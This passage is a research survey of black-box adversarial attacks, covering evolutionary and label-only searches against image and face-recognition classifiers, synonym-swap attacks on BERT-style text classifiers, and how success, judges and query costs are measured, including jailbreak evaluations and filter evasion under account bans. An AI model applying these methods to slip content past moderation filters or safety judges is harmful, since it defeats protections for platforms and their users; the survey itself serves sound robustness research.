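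Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, applied the method to a network that reads handwritten digits and to another trained on CIFAR-10. The search needed the network's full list of output values. It aimed for the second most likely class and ran until it got there, so the success rate of 100% follows from the stopping rule. The informative result is the size of the perturbations:

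| Method and data | Population of 25 | Population of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple genetic algorithm, digits | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| Covariance matrix adaptation, digits | 1.46 | 1.83 |
| Covariance matrix adaptation, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 2.83 |

The values are Euclidean distances from the original. Of the four algorithms that Luo and colleagues tried on digits, covariance matrix adaptation found the smallest changes with 25 candidates and the largest with 100. They suggest that the extra selected candidates add noise to the update in an easy problem but help in a problem with more dimensions. This is plausible, since a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions and a digit has 784, but two datasets can't establish it. Luo and colleagues give no query counts, and a generation of 100 uses four times as many queries as a generation of 25, so these figures don't show which population size was more efficient.

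The covariance matrix becomes very large as images grow. It has about 308,000 distinct entries for an image of a digit, 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 picture and 11 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. Attacks on larger images therefore tend to keep only the diagonal, which holds one variance per feature, and lose the information about which features should change together.

### An evolutionary attack with one candidate

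Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, modified covariance matrix adaptation to work with hard-label feedback. Their method is evolutionary, but each round has one parent and one offspring, so it keeps a single candidate, like the Boundary Attack. It adds a record of which changes have succeeded.

The search starts from an image that already produces the wrong answer and works towards the original photograph. Each round, it draws random noise at 45 by 45 pixels, keeps one twentieth of the values and sets the rest to zero. It is more likely to keep values that took part in earlier successes, and it varies them more. It then enlarges the noise to 112 by 112 pixels, adds it to the current image, shifts the image towards the original photograph and queries the system once. If the new image still produces the wrong answer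 and is closer to the original, it replaces the old one.

Dong, Su and colleagues proved that without the pull, the chance that a random step improves the candidate falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of pixel values. The search strengthens the pull if more than one in five recent attempts succeeded and weakens it if fewer did.

They tested the method on three face-recognition networks with photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. One test used 500 pairs of photographs of the same person and tried to make the network see two different people. On the SphereFace network, the average squared change per pixel value was:

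| Queries | Dong, Su and colleagues | Boundary Attack | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 0.000089 | 0.0093 | 0.0029 |
| 10,000 | 0.000034 | 0.00070 | 0.0013 |
| 100,000 | 0.000013 | 0.000019 | 0.000071 |

At 5,000 queries, the new method's error is about a thirtieth of that of OPT, the better of the other two methods. By 100,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's error is almost as low as the new method's. Remembering successful directions saves queries but doesn't change the final image much.

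Most of the improvement came from having fewer numbers to search, as with Shukla and colleagues' smooth patterns, and less of it came from that memory. Dong, Su and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the same error after 10,000 queries. Without learning variances or choosing which pixel values to change, the error was 0.00026, already less than half the Boundary Attack's. Learning the variances reduced it to 0.00024, and choosing values by their record reduced it to 0.00017. The complete method, which also searches the smaller image, reached 0.000034. Shrinking the search image much further, to 15 by 15 pixels, left larger perturbations.

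They also tried ten pairs of photographs on a commercial face-verification service from Tencent, using only a yes-or-no answer they derived from its similarity score. After 10,000 queries, their method's error was 0.0025, compared with 0.016 for the Boundary Attack. But 0.0025 is still 65 to 170 times the method's error in the corresponding test on the three research networks. Ten pairs are too few to say how typical the gap is.

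### Searching the inputs of an image generator

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) searched for new pictures, whereas the attacks above all change an existing one. It used generative adversarial networks, image generators that turn a list of random numbers into a picture of a requested class. Each candidate was one such list, a point in the generator's latent space, with 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. The search could therefore change a digit's whole shape by altering a few numbers.

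The algorithm used the complete evolutionary cycle. It drew three candidates at random and made the best a parent, exchanged a stretch of numbers between two parents, and added random noise. The best settings used 50 candidates for digits and 100 for objects, over 400 generations. Fitness depended on the classifier's probabilities:

fitness = (1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p_true)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and p_true is the probability of the class the generator was asked to draw. For a picture of a 3, if the classifier gives 0.50 to "3" and 0.45 to "9", the fitness is 1.45. If it gives 0.45 to "3" and 0.50 to "9", the label is wrong and the fitness rises to 1.50. If it gives 0.01 to "3" and 0.99 to "9", the fitness is only 1.01. The population therefore moves towards the boundary, and an image classified correctly with low confidence can score higher than one misclassified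 with high confidence.

With this fitness, the classifiers mislabelled 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the generated objects. A simpler fitness, one minus the highest probability, gave 24% and 58%. These rates aren't comparable with those of the one-pixel attack, because Su and colleagues counted original pictures for which the attack succeeded, while Nesmachnow and Toutouh counted every misclassified picture their search generated, including near-copies. Results also varied widely between digits. Of 1.5 million digits, the search produced 108,399 misclassified 3s but only 1,698 misclassified 9s. Nesmachnow and Toutouh report that people could recognise all the pictures correctly, but people almost certainly didn't check millions of them one by one.

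The paper compared the population with a local search that varied one candidate at a time and restarted after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With the same number of evaluations, the population produced 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified objects. (The paper gives 21.64% and 26.65% because it divides the difference by the population's total.) This is the fairest evidence here that a population can beat a single candidate. The way of counting may favour the population, though, because a population that has settled among misclassified pictures keeps producing more of them, whereas the local search eventually restarts.

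### When is a population worth its queries?

With a budget of 1,000 queries, a single-candidate search can make up to 1,000 successive improvements, while a population of 50 can run for only 20 generations. The population does better only if one update based on 50 classifier responses improves the search more than 50 small, successive corrections would.

Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, provide a direct test with hard-label feedback. EvolBA uses covariance matrix adaptation with a diagonal matrix and 117 offspring per generation. It reverses the direction of offspring that fail to fool the network, much as HopSkipJump does, so that failures also contribute to the next step. Tajima and Ono compared it with HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on 50 photographs and four networks. The table gives the average Euclidean distance from the original:

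| Network | EvolBA, 2,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 2,000 | EvolBA, 30,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 30,000 | Boundary Attack, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.5 | 50.3 | 1.85 | 31.5 | 2.05 |
| ViT | 29.0 | 21.4 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

HopSkipJump leads on three of the four networks at 2,000 queries, but EvolBA leads on three at 30,000. The largest gap, on Inception-v3, is weak evidence that keeping a population helps, because the Boundary Attack also follows a single candidate and reached 2.05 there. Something else must have gone wrong with HopSkipJump. On the other three networks the final differences are small, and one of them favours HopSkipJump.

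A better starting image made more difference early on. Tajima and Ono started EvolBA from a copy of the original photograph in which they had replaced the fine detail with that of a fractal pattern. With this start, EvolBA was ahead of HopSkipJump on all four networks at 2,000 queries. HopSkipJump started from random noise and might have gained as much from the same kind of starting image.

Another experiment varied the number of offspring while holding the budget at 30,000 queries. The average distance was 2.26 with 39 offspring, 1.96 with 117 and 2.09 with 234. The budget allows at most 128 generations with 234 offspring, compared with 769 with 39. The results rise and fall irregularly between these sizes and come from only ten images, so they don't identify a best population size, but they suggest that a sixfold increase helps little.

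However, EvolBA's offspring all come from one cloud around one centre, so it tests the value of a larger sample more than that of searching several regions. Tajima and Ono recognise that covariance matrix adaptation is a fairly local search, and added an occasional jump to a different area. By 30,000 queries, the jump had changed the average distance by less than 5% on every network.

If diversity is the aim, a search could also draw new random candidates. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared small random steps with new random perturbations on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. It estimated that with the smallest steps, candidates took around 50 queries to stop depending on earlier ones, while new perturbations were independent at once. It also measured the gap between each method's rate of wrong labels and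 the rate under uniform random sampling. New perturbations had the smallest gaps, at 0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the smallest steps. But the new perturbations were uniform random samples, so their gap should have been almost zero. The standard errors were around 0.1, so much of the difference may be noise.

None of the methods in that comparison selected for better candidates, and the comparison did not measure attack success. Xu, Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that random sampling is generally the best strategy. Their result is about how quickly a search covers a space, and fast coverage is useful before the search has found anything promising. After that, small steps from a good candidate use what the search has already found.

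A population is therefore easiest to justify when the classifier returns scores, the search has few numbers to adjust, and good candidates lie in several separate regions. The latent-space search met at least the first two conditions. A population can also suit discrete choices, such as which pixels to change, where there is no slope to follow. *RLGPA* credits SparseEvo, a label-only attack that evolves sets of pixels, with strong results on two types of network. Word choices are discrete too, and some attacks on text classifiers keep populations of sentences.

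A population is more likely to waste queries when feedback is hard-label, the boundary is smooth and the budget is small. Single-candidate methods are still improving in this setting. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum to the kind of search that OPT introduced, which adjusts one direction at a time. With momentum, each adjustment also takes account of earlier ones. They report better query efficiency than 13 other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

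A diverse population can also find many different failures, where a single-candidate search ends with one, and these distances don't measure that benefit. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* describes quality-diversity searches that measure both how good the best candidate is and how many categories of failure they have covered. Ten unrelated errors can be more useful to someone repairing a classifier than one error very close to the original, even if finding them takes more queries.

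## How does the search change when the input is text?

A search on an image can make a pixel slightly darker and test whether the label changes. Text has no equivalent because classifiers read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token is halfway between "film" and "movie". Bisection along a line and small random steps therefore don't work.

One changed word can also reverse the meaning, as when "a riveting film" becomes "a tedious film". Other changes hardly matter to a reader but still switch the classifier's answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a review that advised readers to skip a film and buy the soundtrack. A classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, rated the review negative but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

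Many attacks only swap words for supposed synonyms, and even then there are too many combinations to try them all. With 50 possible replacements for each word, a 20-word review has 1,000 versions with one changed word, 475,000 with two, and about 10³⁴ if any number of words can change.

### Semantic similarity

Image searches rank candidates by their distance from the original. Text searches use semantic similarity, which is how close two texts are in meaning. They estimate it with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v of the two texts:

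similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

If an encoder gave the original review the vector (1, 0) and two altered versions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their similarities to the original would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the search would rank the first higher. The attacker runs the encoder, so comparing candidates this way takes no queries to the classifier.

The attacks described here also use vectors to find replacement words, mostly by taking the 50 words whose vectors are closest to the original word's. These vectors are "counter-fitted", which means researchers have adjusted them to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

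### From a reworded review back to the boundary

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) adapted the label-only search to text. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts with a misclassified input and works back towards the original. To find that input, it replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes; the attack fails if the label is still the same after 30% of the words have been replaced. It then restores original words, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original text, and stops when the next restoration would bring back the correct label.

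A toy classifier adds up word scores and outputs "positive" if the total exceeds 4. Its input is the review "A touching, funny film with a clever script and a fine cast". The words "touching" and "clever" score 2 each, "funny" and "fine" score 1 each, "affecting", "amusing" and "decent" score 0.5 each, and "crafty" scores 0.

| Step | Scored words | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | touching, funny, clever, fine | 6 | positive |
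| Random replacements | affecting, amusing, clever, decent | 3.5 | negative |
| Restore "fine" | affecting, amusing, clever, fine | 4 | negative, kept |
| Restore "funny" | affecting, funny, clever, fine | 4.5 | positive, undone |

Two changed words remain. Replacing only "clever" with "crafty" would also have brought the total down to 4, but the search never tests this replacement because "clever" wasn't among the words it replaced at the start.

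The last stage is a population-based search among texts that keep the wrong label, with similarity to the original as the fitness. Mutation tries restoring one changed word. If that brings back the correct label, it tries the synonyms instead and keeps the misclassified version most similar to the original. Crossover takes each word at random from one of two parents. For example, a review with "moving" and "amusing" and another with "affecting" and "humorous" can produce one with "moving" and "humorous". The search keeps 30 candidates for up to 100 generations. One mutation may take about 50 queries because the method tests every synonym.

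Maheshwary and colleagues tested the method on five types of model and seven datasets, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives results against BERT on single-sentence film reviews (MR), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and news items sorted into four topics (AG News). Success is the share of correctly classified texts that BERT misclassified after the attack. The baseline is TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) that uses the classifier's scores to find the most influential words and replaces them one by one.

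| Texts | Success, Maheshwary and colleagues | Words changed | Success, TextFooler | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91% | 10.7% | 87% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | 99% | 3.1% | 85% | 6.1% |
| AG News | 94% | 12.2% | 87% | 22.0% |

Surprisingly, an attack that sees only labels beats one that sees scores, perhaps partly because its similarity constraint is looser. According to Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, TextFooler requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.878. Maheshwary and colleagues maximised similarity but set no minimum, and their average similarity on MR was 0.67. They also give no query counts, so their method may have used many more queries.

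Restoring original words accounts for most of the improvement after the random start. On IMDB, the starting texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words. Restoration alone reduced this to 6.0%, and adding the population-based search reduced it to 3.1%. Without restoration, the population-based search reached 4.2% but took at least five times as long.

Maheshwary and colleagues also asked people to judge a quarter of the altered IMDB reviews. The judges gave 96% of them the same label as the original review. They rated grammar at 4.44 out of 5 and similarity to the originals at 0.93, on a scale where 0 meant dissimilar, 0.5 ambiguous and 1 similar.

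### Getting by with fewer queries

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search with that of an older genetic attack, which maintains a population of candidate texts. Both attacks need the classifier's scores. Using the same rules for acceptable swaps on 1,000 MR reviews, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% with an average of 3,226 queries, and TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% with an average of 77. The genetic search's success rate was therefore about four percentage points higher, but it used about 42 times as many queries.

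Later label-only attacks try to use fewer queries. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the random start but drops the population. It restores the original word that raises similarity most, then ranks the remaining words again, since each restoration changes how much the others would help. For words it can't restore, it tests five random synonyms and takes the most similar one that keeps the wrong label. It then compares the similarity scores of five more words, which takes no queries, to estimate which direction in the vector space improves similarity, and looks for a synonym in that direction.

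Liu and colleagues gave their method and that of Maheshwary and colleagues 1,000 queries per text against BERT. Both used the same random start, so their success rates were equal and only the quality of the results differed:

| Texts | Similarity, Maheshwary and colleagues | Words changed | Similarity, Liu and colleagues | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.63 | 14.5% | 0.74 | 11.1% |
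| IMDB | 0.83 | 5.6% | 0.89 | 3.6% |
| AG News | 0.61 | 17.8% | 0.74 | 11.0% |

The older method changed more words here than in its original tests, which suggests that the original tests used more than 1,000 queries. But in those tests, Maheshwary and colleagues also discarded results with more than 25% of words changed, which lowered their averages.

Better restoration explains most of HQA-Attack's lead. On a smaller network, Liu and colleagues tested a version that repeatedly chose the best word to restore but picked the remaining synonyms at random. At this budget, it changed 11.7% of words on MR and 11.3% on AG News, compared with 14.0% and 13.9% for the genetic method, which keeps 30 candidates. The full HQA-Attack changed 11.2% and 8.8%.

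Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that such searches settle one word at a time and seldom revisit earlier choices, so they miss good combinations. LBA can change the same position repeatedly. It also screens candidates before querying the classifier, favouring fluent, similar texts with changes at positions where earlier changes often produced the wrong label. Guo and colleagues report that LBA outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models. But LBA chooses positions from the words that differ in the starting text, so it would also miss "clever" in the toy example.

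Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. Their method looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that holds the label in place. It leaves those words alone, randomly alters the others and counts how often the label survives:

retention = altered versions with the original label ÷ altered versions tested

In the toy review, "touching" and "clever" form a pivot set. Their scores add up to 4, and the other two scored words contribute at least 1 even when replaced, so the answer stays positive. The attack then replaces pivot words, and changing "clever" to "crafty" is enough to flip the answer.

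Testing many possible sets of words would use up the queries, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in few pulls. Each set is a machine and each query is a pull, and the method concentrates its queries on sets whose ranking is still in doubt. Liang and colleagues cite a theorem that limits how far the chosen set can fall short of the best one. The limit is very weak with their settings, because it guarantees only a 15% chance that the chosen set's retention is within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

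The reasoning also has a gap, because words that are sufficient to keep a label may not be necessary for it. If a classifier rated any review containing "touching" or "clever" as positive, then in a review with both, keeping either word would preserve the label, and replacing only one wouldn't change it.

PivotAttack still did well with 100 queries per text. Against BERT on MR, it succeeded on 47.5% of reviews, compared with 36.6% for the older method of Maheshwary and colleagues and 41.3% for the best competitor. Against a version of Qwen2.5, a small language model, that Liang and colleagues had trained for the task, it succeeded on 32.1%, compared with 24.5% for the older method and 30.0% for the best competitor. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random in a test on another network, success on MR fell only from 50.6% to 46%, so finding the right words accounts for a modest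 part of the result. PivotAttack did not clearly improve text quality. In the BERT test it changed 5.9% of words, while the older method changed 5.3%.

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines existing attacks. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so a second may work where the first has failed. OASIS runs three in a fixed order, each starting from the original text with whatever queries remain. An evolutionary algorithm chose the attacks and their order by testing chains on MR reviews for high success and few changed words. It kept 30 chains for ten generations, enough for about 300 evaluations. Testing every possible ordered chain of three from the seven attacks once would have taken only 210.

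The chosen chain starts with HQA-Attack. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries, at most 10% changed words and a similarity of at least 0.9. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, OASIS succeeded against a small convolutional network on 52.3% of texts, compared with 36.5% for the best single attack. Against the trained Qwen2.5, the figures were 42.0% and 37.5%. A simple chain of the three best individual attacks reached 40.1% there, so combining attacks accounts for 2.6 points of the gain and the evolutionary search for another 1.9. On AG News, the gain over the best single attack was about one percentage point for both models. On Yahoo, a set of questions sorted by topic, the evolved chain reached 56.5% and the simple one 49.5%. This seven-point gap is hard to interpret, because HQA-Attack alone reached 55.8% and the simple chain, which also starts with HQA-Attack, should have done at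 least as well.

The limits on changes to the text had a larger effect than the choice of search method. In Liu and colleagues' test, HQA-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 1%. Under Chen and colleagues' stricter rules, it succeeded on 43.8% of SST-2 reviews against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The models and reviews differ, but the stricter rules probably explain much of the drop in success.

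### Do synonym swaps preserve the meaning?

All these attacks depend on replacements that keep the meaning of the text, and early human ratings suggested that they largely did. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, judges gave TextFooler's altered film reviews an average similarity of 0.91 on the same three-step scale that Maheshwary and colleagues used.

Morris and colleagues thought that asking whether two texts are similar was too easy a test, because people may say yes if only a few words differ. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the older genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

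They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people did agree on average. This took a minimum similarity of 0.90 between words and 0.98 between sentences, plus a grammar checker. The success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB. The classifiers still made some real errors, but most of the earlier successes had depended on the looser rules.

Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers individual swaps with the changed word highlighted. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored at least "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap was. If a share q of swaps is valid and swaps are independent, an attack with k swaps is valid with probability

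qᵏ

For q = 0.24, this is about 6% with two swaps and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of swaps in each attack, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by TextFooler and three similar methods did not preserve the meaning.

They think this estimate overstates the share of valid attacks, partly because several acceptable swaps together may still change the meaning. But it could also understate that share, because it assumes that whether one swap is acceptable is independent of the others. If all the acceptable swaps were in a quarter of the reviews, about a quarter of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the low ratings for single swaps don't depend on this calculation.

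The lists of replacement words explain many of the failures. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were dictionary synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, 1.55 were different forms of the same word, and about 27 were none of these. A dictionary is a strict standard, so some of the remaining words may be acceptable replacements, but Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate them.

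Swapping in a dictionary synonym can still change a sentence's meaning, because many words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" could replace "recommend", but "urge" could not, although the dictionary lists both as synonyms. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps made by an attack that used dictionary synonyms, and only 20% matched the sense of the original word.

Sentence similarity doesn't reliably detect these errors either. When Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items with antonyms, similarity fell about as much as it did with synonyms. It stayed above roughly 0.80 even when they swapped in up to ten random common words. HQA-Attack's average on AG News was lower, at 0.74, though the two teams may have calculated similarity differently. A search that maximises this score can therefore return a high-scoring text whose meaning differs from the original.

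Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept swaps with higher similarity scores. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's result because the tests differed in difficulty. Hauser and colleagues pooled swaps from four attacks, including many unrelated words, which a similarity score can help to remove. Chiang and Lee tested whether the score could separate a correct synonym from an antonym or a synonym in the wrong sense, which is harder.

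The newer attacks have the same weakness. HQA-Attack and PivotAttack both take replacement words from the 50 nearest in a counter-fitted embedding space. *OASIS* presents as successes a film review that now begins "smoothly speaking" and another that begins "coldly are now two signs". Both passed its similarity threshold of 0.9, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed.

For a sentiment classifier, though, it may be enough that a positive review stays positive, even if some details change. The attacks look better by that standard, but the evidence is inconsistent. In Maheshwary and colleagues' evaluation, judges gave 96% of the altered IMDB reviews their original label. Liu and colleagues had ten volunteers label reviews altered by the same method, and the volunteers were right 84.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% for reviews altered by HQA-Attack. Liu and colleagues don't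 report how accurately the volunteers labelled unaltered reviews, so the attacks may not have caused some of those mistakes.

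## How should an attack be scored, and what does it cost?

In Morris and colleagues' comparison, the genetic text search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search but used about 42 times as many queries. Which attack is better depends on the value of a success and the cost of a query, and the usual measures account for only part of this.

### Success among inputs rejected at first

The attack success rate is the share of initially rejected inputs that an attack gets accepted. Suppose a filter rejects 800 of 1,000 prohibited images, and an attack gets 200 of those 800 accepted. The success rate is then 25%. Counting all accepted images out of the full 1,000 would give 40%, but the filter accepted half of those images without any attack.

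The rate also depends on how many tries the attack gets. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take the number of tries from a published comparison of two attacks that try to make language models answer prohibited requests. The comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first attack had 392 tries per request and the second had one.

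Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier evaluation had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, so that attack may have added little beyond the effect of repeating the request. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different judges. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibits.

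Repeating an input helps an attack only when the system's answers vary. A filter with fixed weights and a fixed threshold always gives the same input the same answer, so an attack on it should be compared with a baseline that makes random changes to the input and uses the same number of queries.

### Size of the change and preserved meaning

Perturbation size measures how far an attack has moved an image from the original. If δ₁ to δ_d are the changes to the pixel values, the two common measures are

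Euclidean size = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

largest change = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 0.5 and a largest change of 0.5. Changing every value by 0.01 gives a Euclidean size of 3.9 and a largest change of 0.01. The first perturbation has the smaller Euclidean size but the bigger largest change, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of attacks.

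Neither measure captures whether the picture still shows the same thing. Someone posting a prohibited picture may not mind visible changes. When Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) tested a commercial filter in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, they found perturbations that were noticeable but left the content intact. They also point out that ordinary image files can't store very small changes. Each colour value has 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range, but many published searches use much finer steps.

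A search that minimises perturbation size ends just past the boundary, so a slight shift in the threshold may cause the filter to reject the result. A success rate measured once therefore doesn't show how long the successes will last.

Preserved meaning is the share of accepted inputs that people still consider prohibited. Researchers can estimate it by having people label a sample. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested attacks that altered harmful replies until an automated judge changed its verdict. Two people independently labelled 80 of the altered replies and agreed on 75. After reviewing the other five, the researchers concluded that all 80 were still harmful. If the sample was random, the true share is very probably above 96%. But these attacks left the harmful part of each reply unchanged, so the result doesn't apply to attacks that rewrite the text, such as synonym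 swaps.

### Passing a filter and obtaining harmful content

When someone already has prohibited content and wants to post it, the right test of an attack is whether the altered content keeps its meaning. Someone who attacks a language model wants the model to produce the content, and a request that gets past the filter may still lead to a refusal, a joke or nonsense. Researchers therefore score the model's reply, usually with another model called a judge.

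The choice of judge can change the conclusion. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that tested language models for harmful output. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues then gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 replies, which came from one attack on two models. Measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%:

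| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers, by hand | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look safer and the moderation model makes it look less safe, while hand labels show almost no difference. The moderation model flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge rated the replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5 did.

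Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors enter the measured rate:

measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and f is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In their example, the attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if h and f are 0.9 and 0.3 for one system and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 5%, the measured rates would be 33% and 19%, and most of the apparent successes would be failures.

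Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 replies that one automated judge had classed as harmful. The replies came from plain requests and four kinds of attack on four language models. The human raters considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support 22%.) On an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this collection, four other automated judges did little better than guessing. This test was hard because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so the four judges would probably be right more often on the full set of replies an attack produces.

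Schwinn and colleagues correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. With a precision of 0.25, a reported rate of 80% becomes 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction. That attack generates many replies and picks the one that a judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The correction can only lower a rate, because people didn't check the replies the judge classed as harmless.

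Schwinn and colleagues also found that people judged the replies to be no more harmful as the attacks went on. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examined one attack that uses the model's gradients and found that it mainly made the model refuse less often. The answers the model did give were about as harmful as before. An attack can therefore obtain harmful answers more often without making any single answer more harmful.

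Human ratings don't establish how dangerous an answer is either. Schwinn and colleagues' raters judged whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work still counted. Wan and colleagues applied a similar standard to requests about weapons and hacking, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Their one annotator couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

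### The price of a query

Most papers on black-box attacks count total queries. This is a fair measure of cost if every query costs the same, as it does for someone who pays a fixed fee per request. But on a social platform, uploading a holiday photograph costs almost nothing, while uploading a picture that the filter rejects can lead to a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries separately. A query is flagged if the classifier rejects it, whether or not it is really harmful. Their formula is

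cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × flag cost

The table covers existing attacks on ResNet-50, with each photograph's original label treated as the "rejected" class. It shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median Euclidean distance of 10, or a typical change of about 0.026 per pixel value. The cost column uses a base cost of 0.001 and a flag cost of 1, and the last column assumes a service bans an account after ten flags.

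| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 954.8 | 96 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1,530.9 | 153 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3,847.6 | 385 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 4,984.7 | 498 |

At these prices, flagged queries make up almost all of the cost. The Boundary Attack uses fewer than half as many queries as OPT but costs 77% as much, because 84% of its queries are flagged, compared with 51% of OPT's. HopSkipJump is the cheapest of the four, but its 953 flags would use up 96 accounts for a single image. RayS does better than HopSkipJump on the other measure of size, the largest change. To reach 8/255, RayS needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged, enough to use up 25 accounts. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged, enough to use up 179 accounts.

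These figures apply if the service evaluates each account separately. If it can link accounts that belong to one person, the search may end much sooner.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the rules that platforms published in 2023 to estimate how much more a flagged query should count against an attack than an unflagged one. Facebook stopped an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. They concluded that one flagged query should count as much as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. They call this an educated guess because platforms reveal little about how they enforce their rules.

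They also found that attacks can reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 if they make more unflagged ones, but the total number of queries then rises, in some cases by a factor of hundreds.

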